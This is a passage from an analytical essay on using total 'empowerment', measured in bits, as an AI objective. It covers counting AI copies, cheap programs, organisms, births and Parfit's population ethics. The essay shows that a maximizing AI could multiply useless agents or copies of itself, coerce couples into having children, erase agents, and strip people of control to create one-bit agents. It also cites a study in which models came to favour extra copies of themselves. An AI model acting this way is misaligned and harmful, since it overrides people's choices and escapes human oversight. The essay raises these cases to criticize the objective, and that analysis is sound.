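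The result is still not 0 bits, because the measure depends on the chance of attaining each goal. At the recommended exponent of 2, a goal that is sure to be attained counts as 1 and one with an even chance counts as ¼. Someone alone at the lamp is sure to attain either goal, which gives $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit. If the goals concern only how the lamp ends up, someone who shares it attains each goal half the time, which gives $\log_2(\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = -1$ bit. Giving a second person a switch would then lower a plain sum across people from 1 to −2, and each further person would lower it by another bit. An AI maximizing this sum would have reason to keep newcomers away from lamps that people already use.

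Heitzig and Potham rule out negative values by requiring that every state, including the present one, satisfies some possible goal. The lamp starts off, so the goal "lamp off" already holds and counts in full. Ignoring a small discount for delay, each person who shares the lamp has $\log_2(1+\tfrac14)$, or about 0.32 bits. Four such people have a total of 1.29 bits, which is more than the lamp can provide. A person with no switch also gets 0.32 bits, because the lamp comes on half the time without their help. A plain sum would therefore rise with every spectator the AI created.

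The spectator's score comes from luck, which the formula does not subtract. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a statistic that could help to separate luck from control by comparing how often people who pursue a goal reach it with how often they would reach it by chance. The lamp result also depends on the model of how people behave. If the model includes a social norm that only the householder touches the switch, the householder has the full bit again. Heitzig and Potham do not simply add up people's scores, and they note that they have not studied how one person can influence another's power.

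### Measuring everybody's control together

Double counting disappears if the AI measures how much all the agents' actions together can influence the outcome. This joint capacity can't exceed $\log_2 K$ bits when there are $K$ states, so the lamp gives 1 bit for any number of switches. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, describe the environment as a "choke point" that every agent's influence has to pass through. For two agents with actions $A$ and $B$, they use a standard result about shared channels, which limits the agents' information rates $R_A$ and $R_B$:

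$$R_A \le I(A;R\mid B), \qquad R_B \le I(B;R\mid A), \qquad R_A + R_B \le I(A,B;R).$$

The vertical bar means "given that we already know the other agent's action". With the two-switch lamp, each agent alone could have up to 1 bit, but the two together can have no more than 1. They could split that bit in any way, such as 1 and 0 or half each. The sum of $n$ bits comes from adding the individual limits and ignoring the limit on the group.

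Joint capacity measures a group's total control but not how that control is divided among its members. Ten people who each control one lamp have a joint capacity of 10 bits. The joint capacity is still 10 bits if the AI gives all ten switches to one of them, or to a program that belongs to the group. An AI that maximized joint capacity would have no reason to prevent or reverse either transfer. The limits on the individual rates don't determine who holds the control either, since they allow many different splits.

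Joint capacity can also include control that the members of a group can't exercise on their own. For example, a lamp might turn on if two people both vote for on, turn off if both vote for off, and follow a coin toss if they disagree. The two people have at most half a bit if they vote independently. Always voting alike gives them a full bit, but requires a common signal. If the AI sends that signal, the AI decides whether the lamp turns on, although the full bit still counts as the people's joint capacity. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that such coordination adds nothing to what the agents can send once the information in the shared signal is subtracted. Coordination also never more than doubled capacity in their numerical search over small two-agent channels, but they did not prove that this holds in general.

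Using joint capacity removes the reward for adding a thousandth switch to the same lamp, but not for adding a new lamp with its own program, as in the cellar full of programs. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could instead define the collective power of every possible group of people and base the overall score on all the groups. Simply adding up the groups' power would make double counting much worse. Ten agents form 1,023 groups, and if the agents outside a group leave their switches alone, that group has 1 bit of control over the shared lamp. Adding an eleventh agent would raise the total from 1,023 bits to 2,047.

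### Counting copies

When software controls the switches, it is often unclear how many agents there are. A thousand running copies of one program could be a thousand agents or a single agent with a thousand bodies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on how the law should assign liability for AI agents, considers counting by model type, by instance and by shared goals. The choice also matters for total empowerment, because it determines how many terms are in the sum. The table gives the total for a thousand copies with one switch each, when each agent is scored as if the others do nothing.

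| What counts as one agent | Bits if each copy has its own lamp | Bits if all share one lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Each running process | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The stored program, if its copies can act differently | 1,000 | 1 |
| The stored program, if its copies always act alike | 1 | 0 |
| Each separate history, once all the histories differ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The zero arises because a thousand simultaneous flips cancel out. A thousand and one would give 1 bit.

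Counting each running process as a separate agent gives the highest total, and it is least plausible for identical copies that receive identical input. Crediting each copy with its own bit assumes that it flips while the others stay still, but if the program has no random element, either all the copies flip or none does. Effective empowerment doesn't help here. If the copies act alike, anyone who sees what one of them did knows the state of all thousand lamps, so each copy gets a full bit for the same single choice.

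It is also hard to say what counts as one process. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. One candidate is the physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model. But a data centre may compute one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may process many conversations at once. Suppose a thousand conversations each have a switch for the same lamp. Counting by chip gives 10 bits if ten chips run the conversations and 1,000 bits if a thousand chips do. An AI could therefore raise its score a hundredfold by spreading the work over more chips, without changing any conversation.

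Counting by stored program avoids that problem. Beckmann and Butlin report three objections to this method from the philosopher David Chalmers: a model is an abstract object that may never be run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. A program's boundaries are also unclear. *How to Count AIs* describes an agent that receives new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a new system prompt and new conversations, and asks what remains the same. It also notes that systems from different companies can work together seamlessly, so one agent might consist of several programs.

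Beckmann and Butlin favour something close to counting agents by separate history. They think the strongest candidate in the earlier literature is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of hardware. Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues as the same individual even if the conversation passes from one model to another. A conversation that uses two models therefore contains two virtual instances but one thread, so it would add two terms to the sum on the first view and one on the second. Jonathan Birch rejects both because he sees too little psychological connection between one forward pass (the computation that produces a single word or part of a word) and the next. If he is right, an agent lasts for one forward pass, and measuring its empowerment over a longer horizon makes no sense.

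Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over from one step to the next. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. They also propose two views based on personas, the characters a model adopts. If a persona counts as one agent across all conversations, a thousand chats with the same assistant add one agent to the list, and a model that plays ten characters might add ten.

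If agents are distinguished by their histories, an AI can create new agents by making those histories differ. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that concurrent instances of a model have no access to each other's memories, and that an instance is a piece of text combined with a program, so anyone can easily copy or edit it. A thousand identical copies share one history and so count as one agent. If the AI gives each copy a different opening sentence, they count as a thousand agents, and their total empowerment over the shared lamp rises from 0 to 1,000 bits. Unless the score uses a rule that duplicate identities can't exploit, the only limit on this increase is the resources needed to run the copies.

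Language models' answers to the counting question affect how they treat copies. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with their weights, their goal, their preferences or the single running instance. In scenarios with more than one instance, the first three kinds answered "is me" in 70%, 80% and 83% of responses, and the fourth never did. Models trained to identify with something that can exist in many places also came to favour extra copies of themselves that didn't help with the task, which the models almost never approved before this training. Models trained to identify with one instance did not develop this preference. None of these models was maximizing empowerment, so the result concerns their attitude to copying, not how empowerment adds up across agents.

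Beckmann and Butlin think it possible that no way of counting will prove clearly correct. An AI that is unsure would probably weight each one by how likely it thinks it is to be correct. Suppose it is 90% confident that a thousand copies sharing control of a lamp are one agent with 1 bit of empowerment, and 10% confident that they are a thousand agents with 1 bit each. The expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 100.9 bits, almost all of it from the view the AI thinks is probably wrong, so it would still create the copies.

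## What it takes to create software agents, organisms and people

How many agents an AI would create depends on the resources each one needs, how long it takes to make and how many bits of empowerment it adds. A small program needs a few bytes of memory, while a child needs about eighteen years of other people's care. Rough figures for one new agent of each kind follow.

| New agent | Wait before it can act | Main cost | Most bits it can have |
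|---|---|---|---|
| Small program | under a second | a little memory | 20 in ten steps |
| Copy of a large AI model | seconds to minutes | time on a specialized chip | 3 million in an hour of writing |
| Bacterium | about 20 minutes | sugar and warmth | 10 in ten choices of when to turn |
| Child | 18 years to adulthood | more than $230,000 | 120,000 in an hour of typing |

The figures in bits, in the table and below, were calculated from published formulas and do not appear in the papers. Each is an upper limit on channel capacity, so a real agent's capacity would usually be lower.

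### Four hundred million programs in a gigabyte

A program that picks one of 4 actions at each of 10 steps has an empowerment of at most 20 bits, because each step carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The program reaches that limit only if all $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ of its action sequences end in different states. It can do this with 20 bits of memory, which have exactly that many states, by writing each action into the next two free bits. One gigabyte, a fraction of an ordinary phone's memory, is 8 billion bits. That is enough to give 400 million such programs 20 bits of memory each, for a total empowerment of 8 billion bits.

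Each program alone controls its own 20 bits, so this total contains no double counting, and joint capacity gives the same figure.

The programs also need working memory, if only to keep track of which slot comes next. The more each one needs, the fewer fit into the gigabyte.

| Working memory per program | Programs in one gigabyte | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 million | 8 billion |
| 64 bytes | 15 million | 300 million |
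| 1 kilobyte | 1 million | 20 million |
| 1 megabyte | about 1,000 | 20,000 |

Even in the last row, the gigabyte has as many bits as a thousand people who can each choose among a million options.

The totals are far larger if the AI measures empowerment over an hour and counts the whole path of states, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do. A program can then overwrite the same two bits again and again, and every change adds to the path. At a billion steps a second, it would have about 7 trillion bits of empowerment over an hour, about 60 million times as many as the typist with a blank file.

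An AI that writes a program also decides how many actions the program has. Each small program was limited to 20 bits because it had only 4 actions and 10 steps. A single program that can write any contents to the whole gigabyte in one action has 8 billion bits of empowerment after one step. This equals the total for the 400 million small programs, but requires working memory for only one program. So unless a designer limits the size of an agent's action set, the AI may have more reason to build one very large agent than many small ones.

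In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss the same choice for welfare. Vast numbers of tiny minds give the most total welfare if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build it, and a few giant minds do if it grows faster. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size were best. Total empowerment can favour either many small agents or one large one. An agent that picks one item from a menu gains less and less as the menu gets longer, which favours many small agents. Private memory yields bits in proportion to its size, so the saving on working memory favours one large agent.

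### Whether control over a private world is worth anything

A program that can write any pattern to 20 bits of memory has influence over something that matters to nobody else. The nearest published result is the board of useless toggles, which scored higher than real help when measured by channel capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two scores has no upper limit, because the useless board's bits grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the bits from useful help grow only with the logarithm of that number.

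Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed that example to be extreme, and they also simulated more ordinary cases. In 50,000 randomly generated situations, they measured how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happened. The average was 0.497 bits, or 85% of the 0.585 bits of empowerment, so most of the available influence was tied to goals. But every outcome in those simulations was something the person might want, unlike the outcomes in a gigabyte of private memory, and they point out that this favours agreement between the two measures.

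People also value private worlds, which is a reason not to dismiss them quickly. A diary or a saved game may affect nobody else, but an assistant that ignored such things would be a poor one. The diarist cares what the diary contains, whereas the 20-bit program has no preference about its pattern. Channel capacity doesn't measure this difference, so a diary and a meaningless pattern of the same length add the same number of bits.

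Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure depends on what an agent might want, but an AI that writes a program can also choose the program's goals. If the program's possible goals are the 1,048,576 patterns its memory can hold, and it can produce whichever one it pursues, that measure also gives it 20 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on how an AI that maximizes goal attainment can game the choice of goals.

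Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds whose preferences take almost no work to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist or that somebody presses a particular red button at least once. On some accounts of well-being, these minds would be doing very well. A mind with only one such goal would have no power on the goal-based measure, because one goal that is certain to come true counts as $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. A mind with a million different goals that are already satisfied would have about 20 bits, even if it did nothing. A designer can prevent this by requiring that no two goals can be satisfied together, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume for their main theorem.

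The designer could instead count only goals about the world that people share. That would exclude the memory patterns, but also the diary, unless the designer treats human goals differently from a program's. Shulman and Bostrom also give a reason to doubt that a test of which goals are reasonable would help for long. Digital minds could have close equivalents of friendship, knowledge and achievement inside virtual reality, and it is hard to say why those would be worthless if a person's private pursuits are not. The 20-bit program is an easy case because it has no such equivalents.

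### Copies of AI models

Copies of large AI models cost much more than small programs, and they can act on things outside their own memory. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power, and it includes Anthropic's own figures. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

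Suppose each copy writes 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and picks each one from a vocabulary of 100,000. That is 16.6 bits per token and about 3 million bits an hour, the same as 25 typists. If their work doesn't overlap, 30,000 copies have about 90 billion bits in total. Eleven gigabytes of memory filled with the 20-bit programs would give the same total at no running cost. Unlike Anthropic's agents, which write software and run experiments, the programs are no use to anyone.

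Oversight limits what such agents can do, though it is hard to tell by how much. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action on Anthropic's platform before execution, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That rate covers only actions the agents attempted, whereas their empowerment depends on how many of the actions available to them the monitor would have stopped.

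Agents that do real work are expensive to run. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile spent $23,000. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. These costs are per researcher, and one researcher may run many agents at once, so they don't give the cost of running a single copy.

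*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of how many agents the chip supply could support. The estimate is based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many chips manufacturers can build. The hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones, although slow construction of data centres may delay this. On the assumptions above, about 320 million copies would have more bits than 8 billion people typing for the same hour. That number is within the range for the most capable models if the hardware supports the speed assumed here.

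Li and Bye also ask in their title whether there is work for so many agents. A company has reason to stop adding agents when another one would not earn back the cost of its computing time. An AI that maximizes total empowerment doesn't have that reason to stop, because idle agents also add to the total.

### Shulman and Bostrom on digital populations

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could quickly come to outnumber humans. Anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly, and manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as its output covers its cost. Population growth that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. It would continue until some resource ran short, and by then competition could have pushed wages down to the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on.

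Digital minds would probably also need less than people do. They don't fall ill or age, and virtual goods usually cost less than houses and cars. Shulman and Bostrom consider a hypothetical case in which the energy that sustains one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so one person uses as much energy as 120 digital minds. If energy were the only limit, an AI maximizing total empowerment would keep the person only if they had more than 120 times the bits of one such mind or were otherwise useful to the AI. In the earlier calculation, a copy of a language model has 25 times the bits of a typist, so the typist would fall far short of that threshold.

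They also expect digital minds to think thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than humans. A faster mind takes more steps in an hour, which raises its limit in bits. But they cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that, up to speeds well beyond the human level, running a mind twice as fast takes nearly twice the hardware. With that much extra hardware, doubling one mind's speed adds about as many bits as running a second copy, so speed alone gives the AI no reason to prefer fewer minds.

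People could replace a deleted digital mind immediately with a copy of the newest version, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think economic pressure could lead to frequent erasure of obsolete minds. They suggest that these short lives might be a serious wrong, particularly if the minds could have lived long. An AI that maximizes total empowerment would have the same incentive to erase agents even without a market. It would raise the total by replacing an agent whenever the same memory could hold another with more bits of empowerment, and the total would not count any years the erased agent could have lived beyond the horizon used to calculate empowerment.

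The argument in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" concerns minds that have well-being and moral claims on others, which the small programs presumably don't. The paper presents it as a problem for human ethics and looks for a compromise. It compares three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all to digital minds, or giving 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. The paper suggests that it may also be more than 90% as good for humans as the first, because digital minds would create so much wealth.

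An AI that always picks the largest total would reject this compromise if digital minds could get more bits out of the last 0.01% than humans could. A soft maximizer would choose the second and third policies about equally often, as long as its rule is soft enough that a tiny difference in score hardly matters. It would very rarely choose the first.

### Forecasts of how many there will be

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which is a stricter condition than being able to flip a switch. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that somebody would create one by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050.

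Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The table shows how long respondents thought it would take for the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of various numbers of humans. The means exclude respondents who answered "never".

| Humans matched | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
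| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The large gap between medians and means comes from a few people who expected growth to take centuries or longer. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

Some respondents argued that a developer able to train one digital mind would already have enough computing power to run many. Others suggested that people might create large populations of happy digital minds on ethical grounds, including the total view, or that digital minds might want to replicate. Respondents also said that weak demand, energy shortages, government limits and public opposition could slow growth in the number of digital minds. An AI that maximizes total empowerment would have a motive to create digital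 minds even if no customer wanted them, so weak demand would no longer slow growth, but the other obstacles would remain.

Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, counts a system as a digital mind, whether or not it is conscious, if it shows enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to navigate an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. There could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the median case, most are sociable products such as virtual friends and personal secretaries, and a small minority are robots.

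Shiller expects people's interest in such systems to limit their numbers more than computing power does. His calculations from the supply of chips assume that only 0.01% or 0.1% of AI computing capacity goes to digital minds. An AI that controlled all of it could run 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. He also assumes that a virtual friend runs for about six hours a week, since it has little reason to be active when its user is away. An AI that wanted every agent to have options at every moment would run each one for all 168 hours, which is 28 times as long. He leaves out minds that people create but never use, such as a million military drones that nobody switches on. Any of them that could act would add to total empowerment.

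### Engineered organisms

Engineering organisms is slower and less flexible, and the existing ones control very little. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes. In 2020, a team from the University of Vermont and Tufts University presented xenobots, clumps of frog cells under a millimetre wide that can move and push small pellets. A year later, the team reported that some xenobots gather loose cells into new clumps, which then start to move. Biologists had already built a genetic switch into the gut bacterium *E. coli* in 2000. It has two stable states, and a chemical signal or a change of temperature flips it. The one bit of control over the switch belongs to the person who flips it, so the bacterium gains no control.

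*E. coli* controls where it swims by alternating between swimming forward and tumbling into a new direction, about once a second. Ten choices between the two give it at most 10 bits of empowerment, and actually far fewer, because it can't choose which direction a tumble leaves it facing.

Total empowerment can still be large if each agent has very little, provided there are enough agents. In good conditions *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, so 40 doublings, a little over 13 hours, turn one cell into about a trillion, enough for a litre of dense culture. If each cell has one bit of empowerment, the litre has a trillion bits, the same total as 125 gigabytes of the smallest programs. Ordinary bacteria would work as well as engineered ones. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom note that insects may already exceed humanity in total capacity for welfare if welfare grows more slowly than the resources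 a mind requires.

An organism with much wider control would need something like a nervous system, and it would have to develop as animals do. Even a mouse takes about three weeks to be born and several more to mature. Engineering could give such an animal new abilities, but an AI trying to raise total empowerment quickly could copy a software agent while the animal was still developing.

### Births and the weight of later control

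A child is the most expensive of these agents and takes the longest to gain control. The US Department of Agriculture estimated in 2017 that a middle-income married couple would spend $233,610 raising a child born in 2015 through age 17, not counting university. The median OpenAI researcher described above would spend as much on coding agents in about a hundred days, ignoring inflation since 2015.

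A child might have adult control from 18 to 80, while a program with the same number of bits of control could start today. How much this delay matters depends on how much the AI discounts later control. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, control gained at 18 keeps $0.99^{18}$, or 83%, of its weight. With a factor of 0.9, it keeps only 15%.

| Yearly discount | Weight of control gained at 18 | Years the program must run to match the child |
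|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 83% | 49 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 1.5 |

Assuming that control begins at 18 is crude, since a toddler can open cupboards and a ten-year-old can choose books. Counting the years before 18 would make the child worth somewhat more, especially at the lower discounts.

The length of a step matters even more. If the AI applies a discount of 0.99 every second, control 15 minutes in the future keeps only about 0.01% of its weight. That AI would have almost no reason to encourage births, or to do anything else for people that takes more than a few minutes to have an effect. A designer who wants the AI to care about education or health has to choose a discount close enough to 1 for decades to matter, and the AI would then have a reason to encourage births too.

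### Births that the parents did not choose

Two people deciding whether to have a child each have one bit of empowerment from the choice. If the AI takes the choice away and makes sure that a child is born, each parent loses that bit. The child will eventually have, say, 8 bits (256 options), so total empowerment rises by 6 bits.

The AI might be able to coerce the couple without force, by making contraceptives hard to get or by steering them with selected information. It would gain nothing by coercing people who were certain to have a child anyway, so its choice depends on the probability $p$ that they would choose to have one. Leaving them free is worth $2 + 8p$ bits on average and coercing them is worth 8, so the AI does better by coercion whenever $p$ is below three quarters. If it counts the child's future bits at 83% of their full value, the threshold falls to about 70%. At 15%, the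 child adds only 1.2 bits, less than the parents lose, so the AI leaves them alone. For a couple certain to remain childless if left free, the break-even yearly discount factor is about 0.93.

These numbers are arbitrary, and the result reverses if the child gains only 1 bit. But 8 bits is low for a person's whole range of options, and two bits may be too many for the parents. Whether a couple has a child is one yes-or-no outcome, so together they have at most one bit of control over it, as with the lamp with many switches. Counting one bit for the couple would strengthen the AI's reason to interfere.

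The example also shows how little the measure distinguishes between choices. Choosing whether to have a child can shape the rest of a person's life, but it counts for one bit, the same as choosing whether to turn on a lamp. The goal-based measure doesn't help, since Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list among its axioms that the labels on goals make no difference. An AI could therefore compensate each parent for the lost choice with a lamp and a switch. Both parents would have as many bits as before, the child would add 8, and even a rule against lowering anyone's empowerment would allow the exchange.

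An AI that counts software as well as people would have little reason to increase births, because for the price of raising one child it could run an enormous number of programs and gain their bits of empowerment immediately. Births matter most to an AI that counts only humans, because it can't raise its score by creating software agents.

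## What population ethics says about maximizing a total

One question in population ethics is whether having more people can make up for each of them living less well. On the total view, which ranks populations by their total welfare, a large enough increase in numbers can always make up for it. The best-known objection to this view applies equally to an AI that maximizes total empowerment, but the main defences of the view are much harder to apply to such an AI.

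The calculations in bits below restate the philosophers' arguments for total empowerment and do not come from the philosophers.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

*Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) compares two futures for a country. In future A, slow population growth leaves a modest number of people with a very high quality of life. In future B, faster growth leaves twice as many people, all worse off, with poorer housing, overcrowded schools and a smaller share of other resources. Lives in B are still well worth living, and each contains more than half as much happiness as a life in A. B therefore has more total happiness, just as two bottles that are each three-quarters full hold more milk than one full bottle.

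By the same reasoning, C is better than B, D is better than C, and so on to Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. People in Z don't suffer, but they have little besides "muzak and potatoes". Parfit calls this the Repugnant Conclusion. However good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger number of lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. He thinks most people find this hard to accept, and anyone who rejects it has to reject the total view.

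Suppose population A has 1,000 people with 20 bits of empowerment each, for a total of 20,000 bits. An AI that maximizes total empowerment would choose a population of 20,001 agents with 1 bit each over A, because its total is one bit higher. Each person in A can choose among more than a million options, while each of the 20,001 agents can choose between two.

Parfit grants that nobody could face the choice between A and Z in practice, because resources are limited and a poor life uses up many of them before it becomes worth living, like the upkeep in the earlier calculations. He doesn't count this as a defence of the total view, because somebody who holds the view would still have to regret that Z can't be reached. The practical obstacle is also small for software agents, which can run on very little memory.

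### The mere addition argument

Rejecting the total view does not remove the problem, because Parfit reaches a similar result in his Mere Addition Paradox without assuming that view.

| Population | Parfit's description | In bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One group with excellent lives | 1,000 people with 20 bits each | 20,000 |
| A+ | The same group, plus an equally large group with worse but good lives | The same, plus 1,000 people with 8 bits each | 28,000 |
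| Divided B | Both groups at the same level, closer to the top than to the bottom of A+ | 2,000 people with 15 bits each | 30,000 |
| B | The same people after the groups have met | 2,000 people with 15 bits each | 30,000 |

In A+, the two groups live on opposite sides of the Atlantic before anyone has crossed it, so neither has wronged the other. The extra people have lives worth living, and their existence is bad for nobody. Parfit asks whether it would have been better if they had never lived, and he thinks most people couldn't honestly say yes. So A+ is not worse than A, even if we don't think the extra people make the world better.

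A+ and Divided B contain the same number of people, so ordinary ideas about fairness apply. In moving from A+ to Divided B, the worse-off group gains more than the better-off group loses, and the result is more equal. Someone who denies that this is an improvement seems to claim that the best-off people matter most. If someone then crosses the Atlantic and brings the two groups into contact, Divided B becomes B without any change in anyone's welfare.

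B is therefore better than A+, which is not worse than A. If all these populations are comparable, B is not worse than A. But most people also believe that B is worse than A, so they have to give up at least one of the three beliefs. Repeating the steps leads toward Z. If each round doubles the population and leaves everyone with three-quarters of their previous bits, ten rounds turn 1,000 people with 20 bits each into 1,024,000 people with about 1.1 bits each.

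The levelling step is less convincing for empowerment than for welfare. A person who goes from 20 bits to 15 drops from 1,048,576 options to 32,768, while a person who goes from 8 bits to 15 rises from 256 options to 32,768. The first person loses about 31 times as many options as the second gains, even though the second gains 7 bits and the first loses only 5. One could defend measuring in bits by replying that the last million options matter little to somebody who already has plenty, but the logarithm in the formula was not chosen for that reason.

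One objection to Parfit is that his argument involves a trick, because adding the second group seems harmless but the original group ends up worse off in B. He answers by supposing that A+ was the actual state of the world all along, so neither group came first. This works for comparing outcomes, but an AI would start from A, with people who already exist, and moving to B would take five of their 20 bits.

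Parfit also has a stronger version for people who think the inequality in A+ makes it worse than A. It starts from A+, adds a very large number of people with good but much poorer lives, and makes everybody in A+ better off. He argues that it is hard to deny that the result, which he calls Alpha, is better than A+. Then the best-off group repeatedly loses a little while an equally large group gains much more. After enough rounds of adding and levelling, everyone has a life barely worth living, even though every step looked like an improvement.

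This version applies to an AI that builds helpers whose empowerment counts. Each batch of helpers raises the empowerment of existing people, so a rule against lowering anyone's empowerment would let the AI build them. Once the helpers exist, an AI that gives extra weight to the least empowered agents would have reason to transfer control from people to helpers.

### Replacing one person with 21 agents

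The Repugnant Conclusion only compares whole populations, but the total view also applies to changes from one population to another. It treats individuals as replaceable, because a large enough gain to newly created individuals makes up for someone else losing everything. For example, an AI could take all 20 bits of empowerment from one person and use the freed resources to create 21 agents with 1 bit each. Total empowerment would rise by 1 bit, so a total rule permits the exchange, and an AI that always picks the largest total would make it.

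If the AI did this to all 1,000 people in A, there would be 21,000 one-bit agents and 1,000 people who control nothing, and the total would be 5% higher. The AI wouldn't have to kill anyone, because a person whose actions make no difference to anything adds zero bits to the total, the same as a dead person.

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, describes the corresponding exchange for welfare. He imagines AI systems that need so few resources that ten of them can live on what sustains one happy human, each with 100 times the human's well-being. Beneficent Replacement is his name for the claim that such a swap improves the world. If this claim is true, each swap in a world of 100 humans makes the world better, and the best result contains no humans. Under total empowerment, the new agents can each have much less than the person they replace. Ten agents with slightly more than 2 bits of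 empowerment each have a higher total than one person with 20 bits.

### Ways out of the paradox

Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) that people oppose it mainly on intuition, which several things can distort. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) list some of them in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion*. People can't grasp very large numbers and are bad at adding up many small benefits. They may also imagine themselves in the populations and prefer the one where they would live well, or picture a life barely worth living as bad when it is good by definition.

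These points give less support to total empowerment. The comparison between 1,000 people and 20,001 agents involves numbers that anyone can grasp. The definition of a bit also doesn't guarantee that an agent with one bit has a good life, or any life that could go well or badly.

Parfit's tentative answer is that some goods outrank any amount of lesser ones. He would prefer a Century of Ecstasy to a Drab Eternity, an endless life of muzak and potatoes in which every day is just worth living. He would make a similar claim about populations. Suppose the world loses Mozart's music in the move from Alpha to the next population, and loses Haydn's and then Venice in later moves. One might hold that a change involving such a loss is for the worse, even if it greatly benefits people who are worse off. Parfit calls this view Perfectionism and admits that it sometimes seems crazy to him, partly because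 the quality of music declines gradually from the best to the worst, with no obvious place to draw a line. But he sees no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

A designer who counts bits can't adopt perfectionism, because every bit has the same value. In the earlier example of the couple, the choice to have a child counts as much as the choice to turn on a lamp. The designer could give some choices more weight, but would then need to know which choices matter to people, and empowerment was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

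Others deny that adding good lives improves the world. Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, David Heyd and Krister Bykvist have discussed a version that ignores the welfare of anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes compared. If the people in A also exist in Z, A is better because they are worse off in Z. If A and Z contain entirely different people, this version ranks them as equal or can't compare them, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

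Denying that extra lives are good also doesn't stop the mere addition argument, which requires only the weaker claim that extra lives don't make the world worse. Blocking the argument at that step means saying either that it would have been better if the people across the Atlantic had never existed, or that A and A+ can't be compared. Average and critical-level rules imply the first in at least some cases, and they have problems of their own.

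### Arrhenius's theorem and the 2021 statement

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no ranking of populations meets all five of the following conditions, which he thinks most people would find hard to reject.

| Condition | What it requires, other things being equal |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | Of two populations of the same size, an equal one in which everybody is better off than everybody in the other is better |
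| General Non-Extreme Priority | Raising enough people from very low to very high welfare can make up for a slight loss to one person |
| Non-Elitism | Gains to enough worse-off people can make up for a slight loss to one better-off person |
| Weak Non-Sadism | Some number of terrible lives is bad enough that adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good |
| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living |

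Ranking populations by total welfare meets every condition except Weak Quality Addition. Under this ranking, enough lives barely worth living outweigh any amount of suffering and any number of excellent lives. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He uses Weak Quality Addition because a few philosophers accept the original Repugnant Conclusion, and earlier proofs did not count against their view. Someone can accept the original conclusion and still reject the stronger one, for example by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

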